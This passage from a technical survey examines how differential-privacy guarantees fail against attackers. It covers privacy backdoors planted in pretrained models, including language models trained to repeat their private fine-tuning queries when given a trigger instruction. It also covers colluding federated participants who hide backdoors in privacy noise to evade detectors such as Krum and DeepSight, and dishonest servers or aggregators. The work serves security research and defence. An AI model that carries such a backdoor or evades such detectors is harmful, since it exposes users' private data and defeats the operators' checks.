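The team trained 128 models, too few to establish such large values by counting wrong guesses, so the exact figures presumably depend on an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The violation is unsurprising because the two datasets differ in 256 records after deduplication, and the proof for noisy SGD does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ for that many.

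A proof for the whole system would have to include the deduplication step. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows that, through deduplication, adding or removing one record can affect at most as many records as the largest cluster of near-duplicates contains. The bound may be useful on clean data, but an attacker who can insert hundreds of near-duplicates can enlarge that cluster and so loosen the bound.

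Insiders may find other gaps in the system that runs the algorithm. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) identified several such gaps in their own platform for analysing data from many devices. A compromised operator could use them to bypass the privacy guarantee, though the paper also shows how differential privacy could reduce the leakage through two of them.

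### A corrupted starting model

Many trainers download a model and fine-tune it on private records, but the model's supplier may have altered it to reveal those records. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of image and text models before supplying them, and had no access to the fine-tuning. Parts of each altered network stored individual training examples and then stopped changing, so the examples survived to the end of training. When fine-tuning had no privacy protection, an attacker who could inspect the finished model recovered recognisable photographs and nearly perfect sentences.

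After fine-tuning, the tampering lowered the image model's accuracy from 95% to 83% on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. This drop might make a careful user suspicious, but Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for it by releasing a larger model.

In the attack on noisy SGD, the attacker only tries to find out whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker alters the model so that only this record would push a few chosen parameters in a fixed direction, with a gradient of nearly the full clipping length $C$. The privacy proof has to cover this worst case, but ordinary training rarely produces it. After fine-tuning, the attacker queries the model on the target record and compares the output with that of the original model.

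In their main experiments, the victim fine-tuned only the last layer of a small network for CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=1$ and $q=0.01$. Feng and Tramèr calculated the leakage from the resulting distributions:

| Proven $\varepsilon$ | Calculated leakage | Share of the proven bound | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 72% | 43% |
| 8 | 5.8 | 72% | 42% |

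When the victim fine-tuned the last three layers at $\varepsilon=3$, the share was 72% and accuracy was 52%. These figures assume that the whole gradient falls on the chosen parameters. In practice at least 97% of it did, so the actual leakage is slightly lower.

The attacker never sees the intermediate models. The calculation compares the same two distributions that Steinke and colleagues use for linear losses, because every use of the target record adds the same signal to the final parameters. At $\sigma=1$, the attacker misses some information by seeing only the sum of the updates, which probably explains much of the remaining gap between the leakage and its proven limit. Feng and Tramèr found that this gap narrows as the noise increases, so stronger noise reduces the total leakage but lets this attacker reach a larger share of the limit.

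Feng and Tramèr calculated the leakage instead of estimating it from many training runs, and they assumed that the altered parameters keep working throughout fine-tuning. An attacker who also sets the starting values of the final layer can ensure this, but many users set those values at random themselves. The attack then sometimes fails, and the calculation ignores these failures. The accuracies are also far below the roughly 80% that private training can reach on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon\approx8$, so the experiment does not show the same leakage from a model that anyone would deploy.

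The result still undermines a common reason for choosing a large $\varepsilon$, which is the assumption that someone who sees only the finished model will learn much less than the proof allows. Whoever supplies the starting model can remove most of that gap. Feng and Tramèr conclude that values of $\varepsilon$ above 8, which at least one production system has used, are unsafe when the starting model comes from an untrusted supplier.

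Other attackers may use a less precise method that is easier to carry out. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, trained language models further on the records they wanted to detect. Fine-tuning then reinforced the model's memory of a record if the victim's data contained it; otherwise the memory faded. In a 125-million-parameter model, the attack raised the detection rate for personal details hidden in the fine-tuning text from 4.9% to 87.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, without harming performance on ordinary text. The detection rate also rose, to 66.4%, for details of the same kind that the attacker had not targeted.

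The attack's success depended on how the victim fine-tuned the model. With LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones, poisoning raised the detection rate from 2.0% to 32.6%. Wen and colleagues did not test noisy SGD. They inserted each personal detail ten times, so a privacy guarantee that covers one record would not have fully protected these details.

### Stealing the fine-tuning data of a language model

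Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, extracted private data rather than only detecting records the attacker already had. They trained language models to respond to a special instruction by repeating user queries from their training data. After someone else fine-tuned such a model on private queries, the same instruction made it repeat the private queries. To extract them, the attacker needed only to query the fine-tuned model.

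The tested models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the first word of every query and how many queries began with it. The attack depends on a default setting in some popular fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the user's queries as well as the answers. Training the model to predict only the answers should therefore weaken the attack.

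Zhang and colleagues also tried noisy SGD, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems. They scored each stolen query by how much of its opening matched a real one, with 100 for a perfect copy:

| Fine-tuning | Correct answers on a mathematics test | Average match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without privacy | 14.0% | 50.9 |
| Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=100$ | 4.6% | 1.3 |
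| Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=16$ | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=8$ | 2.2% | 1.0 |
| Noisy SGD, $\varepsilon=4$ | 1.2% | 0.9 |

Noisy SGD stopped the attack at every setting, but at $\varepsilon=100$ the privacy guarantee is too weak to explain this, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100}$. The private models had probably learned too little to reveal much. The same Llama model, fine-tuned without a backdoor or privacy, scored 14 and 20 on two other datasets, so a score near 1 suggests that private training had damaged the model's general ability to produce plausible queries. Waheed and colleagues' private Llama model remained useful, but it was trained on over 67,000 sentences for a much easier task.

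These results do not justify choosing $\varepsilon=100$. Unlike Feng and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues did not adapt their backdoor to clipping and noise. An attacker who expects noisy SGD could prepare the starting model accordingly, and at $\varepsilon=100$ the proof would offer almost no protection.

### Poisoning one of PATE's teachers

In PATE, an attacker could try to make Jane's record an outlier for the one teacher that trains on it. No published experiment seems to have tested this, so the following argument relies on the proof.

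Suppose the attacker succeeds completely, so that Jane's teacher labels her scan correctly if it trained on her record and incorrectly otherwise. The teacher still casts only one vote per query. The worst-case privacy loss per query already allows for her record changing that vote every time, so poisoning cannot raise the total loss above the bound. As with noisy SGD, poisoning can bring the actual loss closer to the bound.

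The attacker also has to get the poisoned copies to the teacher that has the original record. If PATE shuffles the records among 250 teachers, the attacker needs 2,000 copies to give that teacher an average of eight. Every other teacher then also receives about eight and will tend to give the wrong label too, so the ensemble agrees strongly and a single dissenting vote hardly affects the result. If the owner instead assigns images by the sum of their pixel values, as Levine and Feizi did for their certificates, all copies go to the same teacher as the original and eight are enough. A rule that makes certificates possible can thus reduce the number of copies this attack needs, though the limit of one vote still applies.

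The closest experiment used a single teacher and no noise. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher on private data and a student on the teacher's predictions for other examples. For many private records, membership inference worked almost as well on the student as on the teacher. In one case, the teacher's predictions on ten other images, only two of them of birds, revealed with 73% accuracy whether it had trained on a particular picture of a parrot. Poisoning the teacher's data increased the leakage through the student.

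Keeping private records from the student is therefore not enough to protect them. Jagielski and colleagues trained their student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, whereas a PATE student is trained only on the winner of a noisy vote among many teachers. They left attacks on such ensembles to future work.

PATE's vote and noise don't protect a teacher's training data from an intruder who copies the teacher itself. If 250 teachers shared CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each would have about 200. Eight poisoned copies would then make up about 4% of a teacher's data, over a hundred times the share that was enough to expose data in the *Truth Serum* experiments.

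## Dishonest participants in federated noisy SGD

In most of the attacks so far, an honest trainer held all the data and ran the training code. In federated learning, the data's owners keep their records and do part of the training themselves. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own records and sends back the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round with a new group. An attacker who takes part therefore controls both some of the records and the code that processes them.

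### Who clips and who adds the noise

If the participants trust the server, it can clip each update to length $S$, sum the updates and add noise once. The guarantee then usually covers a whole participant, so adjacent datasets differ in everything that one participant holds. If the participants don't trust the server, each can run noisy SGD on its own device and send only noisy updates. The guarantee then usually covers single records, but it also protects them from the server.

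Having every participant add noise reduces accuracy more than having a trusted server add it. If 30 participants each add noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise in their sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{30}\,s$, about 5.5 times what a trusted server would add to give the same protection.

An honest participant's own noise protects its records whatever the others send. Some analyses also count the other participants' noise, which gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ against anyone who sees only the sum. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for one algorithm, where noise from $m$ participants reduces the privacy loss of a step, before accounting for sampling, from $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ to $\alpha/(2m\sigma^2)$. Dishonest participants can skip their noise, or remember it and subtract it from the sum.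 If six out of 30 do so, only 24 shares of noise protect the honest records, and that loss is 25% higher than calculated.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested an attack in which a dishonest participant tries to tell whether another participant trained on a particular record. The attacker sends updates that make the model worse on that record, then checks whether someone else's training makes it better again. With four participants and CIFAR-100 images, the attacker was right 75% of the time without a defence, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise added by the participants ($\varepsilon=8.6$) lowered this to 55%, and noise added by the server ($\varepsilon=5.8$) lowered it to 52%. Noise did much less to hide properties shared by many of a participant's records. On photographs of faces,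 server noise at $\varepsilon=8.1$ lowered the attacker's accuracy at inferring such properties only from 87% to 85%.

Protecting the model is harder because a participant can send an update of any length. In a round with 30 equal participants, the server divides each update by 30, so an attacker can multiply theirs by 30 to cancel the division. Late in training, when honest updates are small, this nearly replaces the shared model with the attacker's. The server has to clip the updates itself, or at least verify their lengths, because an attacker can ignore an instruction to clip. One participant can then move the sum by at most $S$. When Xie and colleagues multiplied malicious updates by 50 or 100 before the server clipped them, the attack hardly improved.

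### The case for noise as a defence

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported that participant-level privacy could weaken a backdoor, but that the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. With one attacker in every round, clipping updates to length 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so clipping rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little noise helped. The noise was meant only to defend against the attack and was too weak for a useful privacy guarantee.

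Naseri and colleagues repeated this experiment with 2,400 participants and a different backdoor, a single white pixel that makes the model read any digit as 0. They also tested enough noise to give a real privacy guarantee:

| Defence | Backdoor succeeds | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Server clips to 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Server clips to 5 and adds weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
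| Server clips to 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Server clips and adds noise, $\varepsilon=8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Server clips and adds noise, $\varepsilon=3$ | 6% | 78% |
| Participants clip and add noise, $\varepsilon=7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Participants clip and add noise, $\varepsilon=3$ | 10% | 62–69% |

Naseri and colleagues concluded that private training defends against backdoors better than clipping or weak noise. Their figures support this only when the server's clipping limit is too loose. With a limit of 3, clipping alone defended about as well as server noise at $\varepsilon=3$ and kept 12 percentage points more accuracy. The reason to add noise here is therefore mainly the privacy it gives. The $\varepsilon$ values for the two kinds of noise are not comparable, because one kind protects a participant and the other protects a record.

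Both papers mostly tested backdoors that honest data can partly correct. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), the attackers chose rare inputs that honest participants are unlikely to have. When they also kept their updates within the server's length limit, they got past all five defences in the study, including clipping and weak noise.

Naseri and colleagues also tested noise that participants add themselves, with 100 participants, 30 of them malicious. The backdoor's success rate fell from 97% to 35% when everyone added noise. When only the honest participants did, the attack worked better than with no defence, because the noise degraded the honest updates and left the attackers' intact.

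### Certificates for a few dishonest participants

Xie and colleagues proved how many dishonest participants a private federated model can withstand, regardless of the attack. The proof requires a trusted server to clip each participant's update and add noise, so that one participant counts as one change in the definition of differential privacy.

Let $F_A$ be the average confidence that trained models give the leading label for an input, and $F_B$ their average confidence in the runner-up. With $\delta=0$, group privacy means that $k$ dishonest participants can lower the ratio $F_A/F_B$ by a factor of at most $e^{2k\varepsilon}$. Including $\delta$, the leading label stays ahead as long as

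$$k\;<\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\log\frac{F_A(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}.$$

They trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 200 participants. The certificates were largest at $\varepsilon\approx0.63$, where they covered about four dishonest participants and the model was 97% accurate. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives each dishonest participant more influence, and a smaller one requires more noise, which makes the models less confident. Better models could not have raised the number of participants covered much, because with $\delta=0.0029$ the formula gives only 4.5 even if every model is completely certain.

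Like the certificates for ordinary noisy SGD, these apply to an average over repeated training runs, and every run adds to the privacy loss. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models, and simply adding up the privacy losses gives a total $\varepsilon$ of about 630. With fewer runs in one CIFAR experiment, they could certify four dishonest participants with 80% confidence at a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15.

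Xie and colleagues also derived certificates for the case where participants add their own noise. In a test with ten participants at $\varepsilon\approx0.4$, the certificates covered up to about 12 poisoned records. The proof assumes that attackers alter only their data and otherwise follow the privacy protocol, including adding the noise. That may be reasonable if the training program runs in a part of the phone that its owner can't modify, but not if the attacker controls the whole device. They left for future work the case where attackers skip the noise.

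### Noise that hides malicious updates

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who fully control their own devices. In its experiments, the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about participants' data, so honest participants add their own noise. The server also runs one of six published defences against backdoors. Most compare the updates with one another and remove or down-weight any that look unusual, while others test how the updated models behave.

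The first experiment used MNIST with $\varepsilon=1$ and 120 participants, 30 of whom took part in each round. Six of the 30 (20%) were malicious. Li and colleagues compared attackers who skipped the noise with attackers who added it honestly. Those who skipped it planted the backdoor almost every time if the server had no defence, but two of the six defences reliably detected their updates. Those who added it had a weaker effect, but the defences could hardly distinguish them from honest participants.

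In a version of this test with unevenly distributed data, a defence called DeepSight reduced the success of noiseless attacks from 99.7% to 13%. When attackers added noise, DeepSight kept every update, and the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time.

The noise hides so much because it is added to every parameter. If a participant sums 50 clipped gradients for a model with a million parameters, the sum has length at most $50C$, but noise of standard deviation $C$ in each coordinate has length about $C\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000C$. Two such noisy updates point in almost unrelated directions, whether or not either contains a backdoor. The server can still learn from them because averaging over many participants and rounds partly cancels the independent noise and keeps the signal the updates share.

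Li and colleagues then showed that colluding participants can exploit the noise the server expects to make each malicious update look ordinary while keeping their combined effect strong. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of tweets, with $\varepsilon=20$ for the two CIFAR datasets and 5 for the others. Averaged over the datasets and defences, the colluders' backdoor succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added honest noise and 51.9% for attackers who added none.

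Some defences removed the wrong participants. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=5$, a defence called Krum kept 97% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. Reversing its decisions would not reliably fix this, because whether the malicious or the honest updates look more unusual depends on how the data are spread among participants.

Weaker privacy sometimes made the model more robust to the attack. On MNIST, the colluders succeeded almost every time against Krum and two other defences at $\varepsilon=5$, but only 11% to 14% of the time at $\varepsilon=10$, when there was less noise to hide the attack. The attack also needs enough colluders in the same round. One defence held the success rate on MNIST to 4% with two colluders in a round, but the rate was 93% with four. When the server chose participants at random, the success rate was above 97% if 20% of participants were malicious,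 between 81% and 98% if 10% were, and lower and less consistent if 5% were.

These proportions are more plausible among a few dozen organisations than among millions of phones. An attacker would need two million devices to make up 20% of a ten-million-phone system, though fake accounts could make this easier if the operator doesn't check who joins.

### What the countermeasures cost

Li and colleagues tried adding noise at the server as well as on the devices. The strongest setting cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 42%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 88% to 11%, which is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. Both layers of noise degraded the honest updates, while the colluders largely avoided the noise added on devices.

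Discarding a random share of the updates reduced accuracy more than it weakened the attack. A shorter clipping length on the participants' devices, which also reduces the noise, made three defences effective again on MNIST, but it cut accuracy from about 91% to between 59% and 67%. A strict deadline for updates might exclude colluders who need time to coordinate, but it would also exclude honest participants with slow phones or poor connections.

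The study shows that an operator who makes participants add noise and runs a standard detector can't expect the two defences to reinforce each other. Each honest participant's noise still protects that participant's data, so the study doesn't show that dishonest participants learn more about anyone's records.

It also does not contradict the certificates of Xie and colleagues. The participant-level certificate covers about four dishonest participants out of 200 and requires a trusted server, while Li and colleagues' main experiments had 24 out of 120 and no server that participants could trust with raw updates. The certificate for participants who add their own noise does not cover attackers who depart from the protocol. The experiments with noise added only by a trusted server also remain valid because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the individual updates in that setting contain no privacy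 noise that could hide an attack.

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This prevents the server from running any detector that inspects individual updates, and it makes clipping harder to enforce. Sun and colleagues suggested that participants could attach a cryptographic proof that their update is within the length limit, though doing this efficiently was still a research problem in 2019.

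### Privacy, tolerance and accuracy

Clipping by the server gives less protection when participants add the noise themselves. In the example with a million parameters, an honest noisy update has length about $1{,}000C$. If the server clips updates to a much shorter length, it shrinks the honest signal along with the noise. If it accepts updates of length $1{,}000C$, an attacker who adds no noise can send a malicious signal of that length, twenty times longer than the longest honest signal. The attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

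Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, found the same square root when they analysed robust averaging rules. Such rules replace the plain average with something less sensitive to extreme updates, such as the median of each coordinate. The usual proofs that they work require honest gradients to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. Let $V$ be the variance of the honest gradients before noise, $d$ the number of parameters, $b$ each participant's batch size, and $C$ the maximum gradient length. With privacy noise, the condition becomes

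$$\frac{1}{\|\nabla Q\|}\sqrt{V+\frac{8dC^2\log(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2b^2}}\;\le\;\kappa ,$$

where $\nabla Q$ is the true gradient, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to a single step, and $\kappa$ depends on the averaging rule and the share of dishonest participants. The true gradient is no longer than $C$, so $b$ has to grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, $\sqrt d$ is about 5,000. The constants make the requirement harsher. With $\varepsilon$ close to 1, $\delta=10^{-6}$ and a tenth of participants dishonest, even the most tolerant rule they considered needs about 17,000 records per participant in every batch.

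The experiment used a model with only 69 parameters and 11 participants, five of them dishonest. A batch of 50 was enough for either privacy or tolerance of the dishonest participants, but both together required a batch of 500. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for robustness.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, therefore asked what any algorithm could achieve. Suppose $f$ of $n$ participants are dishonest, each participant has $m$ records, and $H$ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ from one another. They proved that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, the error is at least about

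$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}\;+\;\frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}\;+\;\frac fn H^2 .$$

The first term is the error from privacy alone, and the last is the error from tolerating dishonest participants alone. The middle term is the extra error from having both, and it equals the first term multiplied by $f/d$. With 20 dishonest participants and a million parameters, it is one fifty-thousandth of the first term. Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm that reaches the bound for smooth, strongly convex losses. So the severe conflict reported in 2021 came partly from the averaging rules and the condition used to judge them, though privacy still adds a lot of error for large models.

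The last term does not shrink as participants collect more records. When honest participants have very different data, a dishonest one can pass off a harmful update as the result of unusual data.

A model with a small error can still have a backdoor. Allouah and colleagues measure error by the model's average loss on the honest participants' data. If no image in that data contains the attacker's trigger, the model can have the lowest possible loss on the data and still produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears.

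A trusted server avoids part of the conflict, because it can look for dishonest updates before it adds noise. In *DP-BREM* (2023), each participant sends such a server its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over time smooths out the randomness of individual batches, which makes honest participants easier to recognise. The server combines these averages with a robust rule and adds noise only to the total. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, the method was more accurate than earlier ones with the same record-level guarantee, and it withstood the strongest known attacks that the researchers tried.

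A second version, DP-BREM+, keeps the participants' data private even if the server is malicious. The parties use cryptography to check the updates and generate the noise together, so individual updates need no noise of their own. The colluders in Li and colleagues' study would have no such noise to hide in here, but they could still try backdoors that stay within the limits of the robust rule.

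## Attackers who control the sampling, the noise or the server

The privacy proofs of noisy SGD and PATE assume that whoever runs the training follows the algorithm. The guarantee for noisy SGD holds even if the attacker knows the sampling rate and the noise scale, as Wang and colleagues describe, but it weakens or fails if the attacker learns the batches or the noise values.

An operator who holds all the data can read Jane Smith's record without breaking the algorithm. The danger in this case is that the operator, through fraud or error, releases a model that leaks more to outsiders than the stated $\varepsilon$ allows. In federated learning, the operator doesn't hold the data and may want to learn about the records in it.

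### What a secret batch is worth

Suppose one noisy step is $(\varepsilon_0,\delta_0)$-private for any record in the batch, and training includes Jane's record with probability $q$. For any set $S$ of outputs, let $P(S)$ be the probability of landing in $S$ when her record is in the batch, and $P'(S)$ the probability when it isn't. An attacker who can't see the batch faces a mixture of the two:

$$(1-q)P'(S)+qP(S)\;\le\;\bigl(1+q(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\bigr)P'(S)+q\delta_0 .$$

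The step therefore has $\varepsilon=\log(1+q(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1))$ and $\delta=q\delta_0$, and a similar calculation gives the same bound with the two datasets swapped. This effect is called amplification by subsampling. For one step with $q=0.01$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the exact Gaussian formula gives:

| Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ if the attacker knows the batch would include Jane | $\varepsilon$ if the batch is secret |
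| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.028 |

Secrecy helps most when the noise is strong enough to hide whether her record was in the batch.

An attacker who chooses the batches weakens the privacy guarantee far more than one who only knows them. In the earlier example of ten thousand steps at $\sigma=4$, knowing the batches raised the Rényi bound on $\varepsilon$ from 1.26 to about 15. Putting Jane's record into every batch raises it to about 430.

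### Shuffled data, accounted for as if sampled

Drawing each record independently produces batches of varying size, which slow down modern hardware, and requires reading the data in random order, which takes time when the dataset is large. Modi and colleagues note that many large-scale implementations instead shuffle the data and cut them into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016, and assumed independent sampling only "for ease of analysis".

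Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much $\varepsilon$ can be understated when the privacy analysis assumes independent sampling but the implementation shuffles the data. For a single pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $\sigma=0.5$, independent sampling gives an $\varepsilon$ below 1.96. Shuffling gives at least 10.99, almost the same as processing the records in a fixed, public order. At $\sigma=1.3$, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.031 for sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

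Their worst case shows why. Suppose every record except Jane's has a gradient of $-1$ and hers has $+1$. Before noise is added, the gradients in each batch of $b$ records sum to $-b$, except in the batch with her record, which sums to $-b+2$, or to $-b+1$ if a blank record takes her place. The attacker doesn't need to know the shuffled order, because that batch stands out from the rest. With independent sampling, the other records in a batch don't indicate whether hers is there.

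Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found substantial gaps over several passes too. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then audited 101 combinations of settings taken from two papers on private image and language models. One of the papers openly reported guarantees for independent sampling while shuffling. The other didn't mention shuffling, but its code used a data loader that shuffles. About two thirds of the settings leaked substantially more than the calculation for independent sampling allows:

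| Training task | Stated $\varepsilon$ | Measured lower limit with shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 text | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI text | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These audits used the published noise levels and numbers of steps, but on a simplified algorithm in which the attacker writes every gradient. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks. They found that a small image classifier trained with batches of 100 and a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1 had an actual $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.46 against an attacker who could write the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, which does not violate the guarantee. When the attacker could write only the target's gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the stated $\varepsilon$. The gap therefore invalidates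 the stated guarantee, but does not show that an ordinary attacker could exploit it.

Careless shuffling can be worse. Some software saves memory by shuffling only within a small buffer. In one audit with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the measured $\varepsilon$ was 0.09 for a full shuffle of 10,000 records, 0.29 for shuffling within buffers of 1,000, and 1.00 for forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. Annamalai and colleagues found batching before shuffling in about 290 public code files, compared with 10,800 that used the correct order, although these files were for training without privacy.

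Trainers can avoid the problem by using a sampling method that their privacy accounting covers. Chua and colleagues used massively parallel computation to make independent sampling practical for large datasets. Another option is random allocation, which uses each record in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of the other records. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation with Gaussian noise gives slightly better privacy guarantees than independent sampling in nearly all settings, at the same noise level and expected batch size.

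### Harm through the order of the data

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can also damage a model without altering any record. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), malicious orderings reduced test accuracy on one benchmark from about 90% to between 11% and 31%. On another, accuracy fell by anywhere from less than two to more than fifty percentage points. Stochastic gradient descent relies on each batch being roughly representative of the whole dataset, so a run of unrepresentative batches can push the model in one direction.

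Group privacy doesn't limit this damage because it bounds the effect of changing records, and this attacker changes none. The certificates for noisy SGD don't limit it either, because they rely on the trainer drawing batches at random. Clipping still caps each record's influence on a step, but the attacker chooses which records are batched together.

The effect on privacy depends on how the attacker picks the order. If the order does not depend on Jane's record, she keeps her guarantee but without amplification, so each use of her record incurs the full privacy loss. If the order does depend on her record, the guarantee may fail. Suppose the attacker sorts the records by some score and cuts the list into batches. Adding her record then moves every later record back one place, which can change many batches, but the proof for one step covers a difference of only one record.

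### Noise that fails to hide anything

Noise gives no protection against an attacker who learns it, and reusing noise is nearly as bad. If two steps share the same noise, an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one noisy sum from the other. Either way, no finite $\varepsilon$ holds in the worst case, but the model still trains normally, so the failure can't be detected from its accuracy.

Even code that nobody has tampered with can have this problem, because computers store real numbers with limited precision. A program that samples Gaussian noise can produce only some of the values it should. Adding the noise to one dataset's gradient sum may therefore give results that are impossible with the slightly different sum from another dataset. An attacker who sees such a result can rule out the second dataset. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated floating-point attacks on private systems,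 including noisy SGD. It also examined timing attacks, which try to infer the size of the noise from the time a program takes to draw it.

One remedy is discrete Gaussian noise, which takes values on a fixed grid and either avoids floating-point numbers or accounts for their effect in $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. An older method truncates and rounds the output, but this reduces both privacy and accuracy. According to the paper, the simple patch of averaging several Gaussian samples may still be open to attack.

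An attacker who controls the noise could also compromise the model's integrity by planting a backdoor. In a large model, honest noise can be much longer than the sum of the clipped gradients, so the attacker could replace it with a vector as long as the usual noise that steers the model towards the backdoor. Clipping wouldn't stop this, because the trainer adds noise after clipping.

Companies also have a motive to cheat, since noise lowers accuracy. A trainer could reduce the noise, apply it only in some steps, or repeat the training with different random seeds and keep the best model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off.

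### A dishonest federated server

Federated systems often combine secure aggregation with distributed noise. Each participant adds a small share of the noise, and the server sees only the noisy sum. This needs much less noise than full protection on every device, but it relies on the other participants being real.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) showed that a malicious server can defeat the combination by adding devices of its own. If those devices send known updates without noise, the server can subtract them from the sum, leaving one person's update protected only by that person's share of the noise.

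Suppose 100 participants are meant to supply noise with a total standard deviation of $4C$, so each adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.4C$. A gradient of length $C$ shifts the full noisy sum by 0.25 standard deviations, but it shifts one participant's update on its own by 2.5. At $\delta=10^{-5}$, the $\varepsilon$ for that single round is about 0.9 if the attacker sees only the sum and about 13 if the attacker sees the individual update.

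A server may not need fake devices. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a server can obtain information about individual participants' data by sending them inconsistent models. The attacks work for any number of participants. They also work when the cryptography is perfect, because they corrupt the inputs to the sum.

In *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), a malicious server altered the model's parameters so that it could perfectly recover participants' inputs in classification tasks, whatever the batch size. According to the paper, the server could still recover inputs under secure aggregation, given enough rounds, but might not know which participant each input came from. The only robust defence the researchers know of is for participants to add noise to their own updates.

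Adding the full noise on the device protects privacy even if the server sends a malicious model, because the proof for noisy SGD holds even when the attacker chooses the parameters. As before, the noise reduces accuracy.

Random selection of participants also gives no privacy amplification against a server that does the selecting, because the server knows who took part and can pick the same phone every round. If the phone secretly samples from its own records, those records still get amplification.

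### A dishonest PATE aggregator

PATE's aggregator sees the exact vote counts after a single query, whereas outsiders in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* needed repeated queries to learn them. The aggregator may also see how each teacher voted, and could then run membership inference on a single teacher without interference from the noise or the other votes. CaPC avoids a central aggregator by counting the votes under encryption.

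If the aggregator leaves out the noise, one changed vote can decide a near-tie with certainty, so no finite $\varepsilon$ holds. Clients would have trouble noticing the omission. In the earlier example of a 210–40 vote, the noise overturns the result only about 0.13% of the time. Over 100 such queries, an honest aggregator has about an 88% chance of returning the leading label every time, as one that adds no noise would.

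A poor assignment of records to teachers also breaks the guarantee, though less obviously. If copies of Jane's record reach $m$ teachers, they can change $m$ votes on each query, and the worst-case Rényi divergence per query rises from $\alpha/\sigma^2$ to $m^2\alpha/\sigma^2$. For 1,000 queries with $\sigma=40$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, placing copies with ten teachers instead of one raises the bound on $\varepsilon$ from 6.0 to about 116. Assigning records in turn can be even worse, as it was for Levine and Feizi's ensembles.

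### Proving that the training was honest

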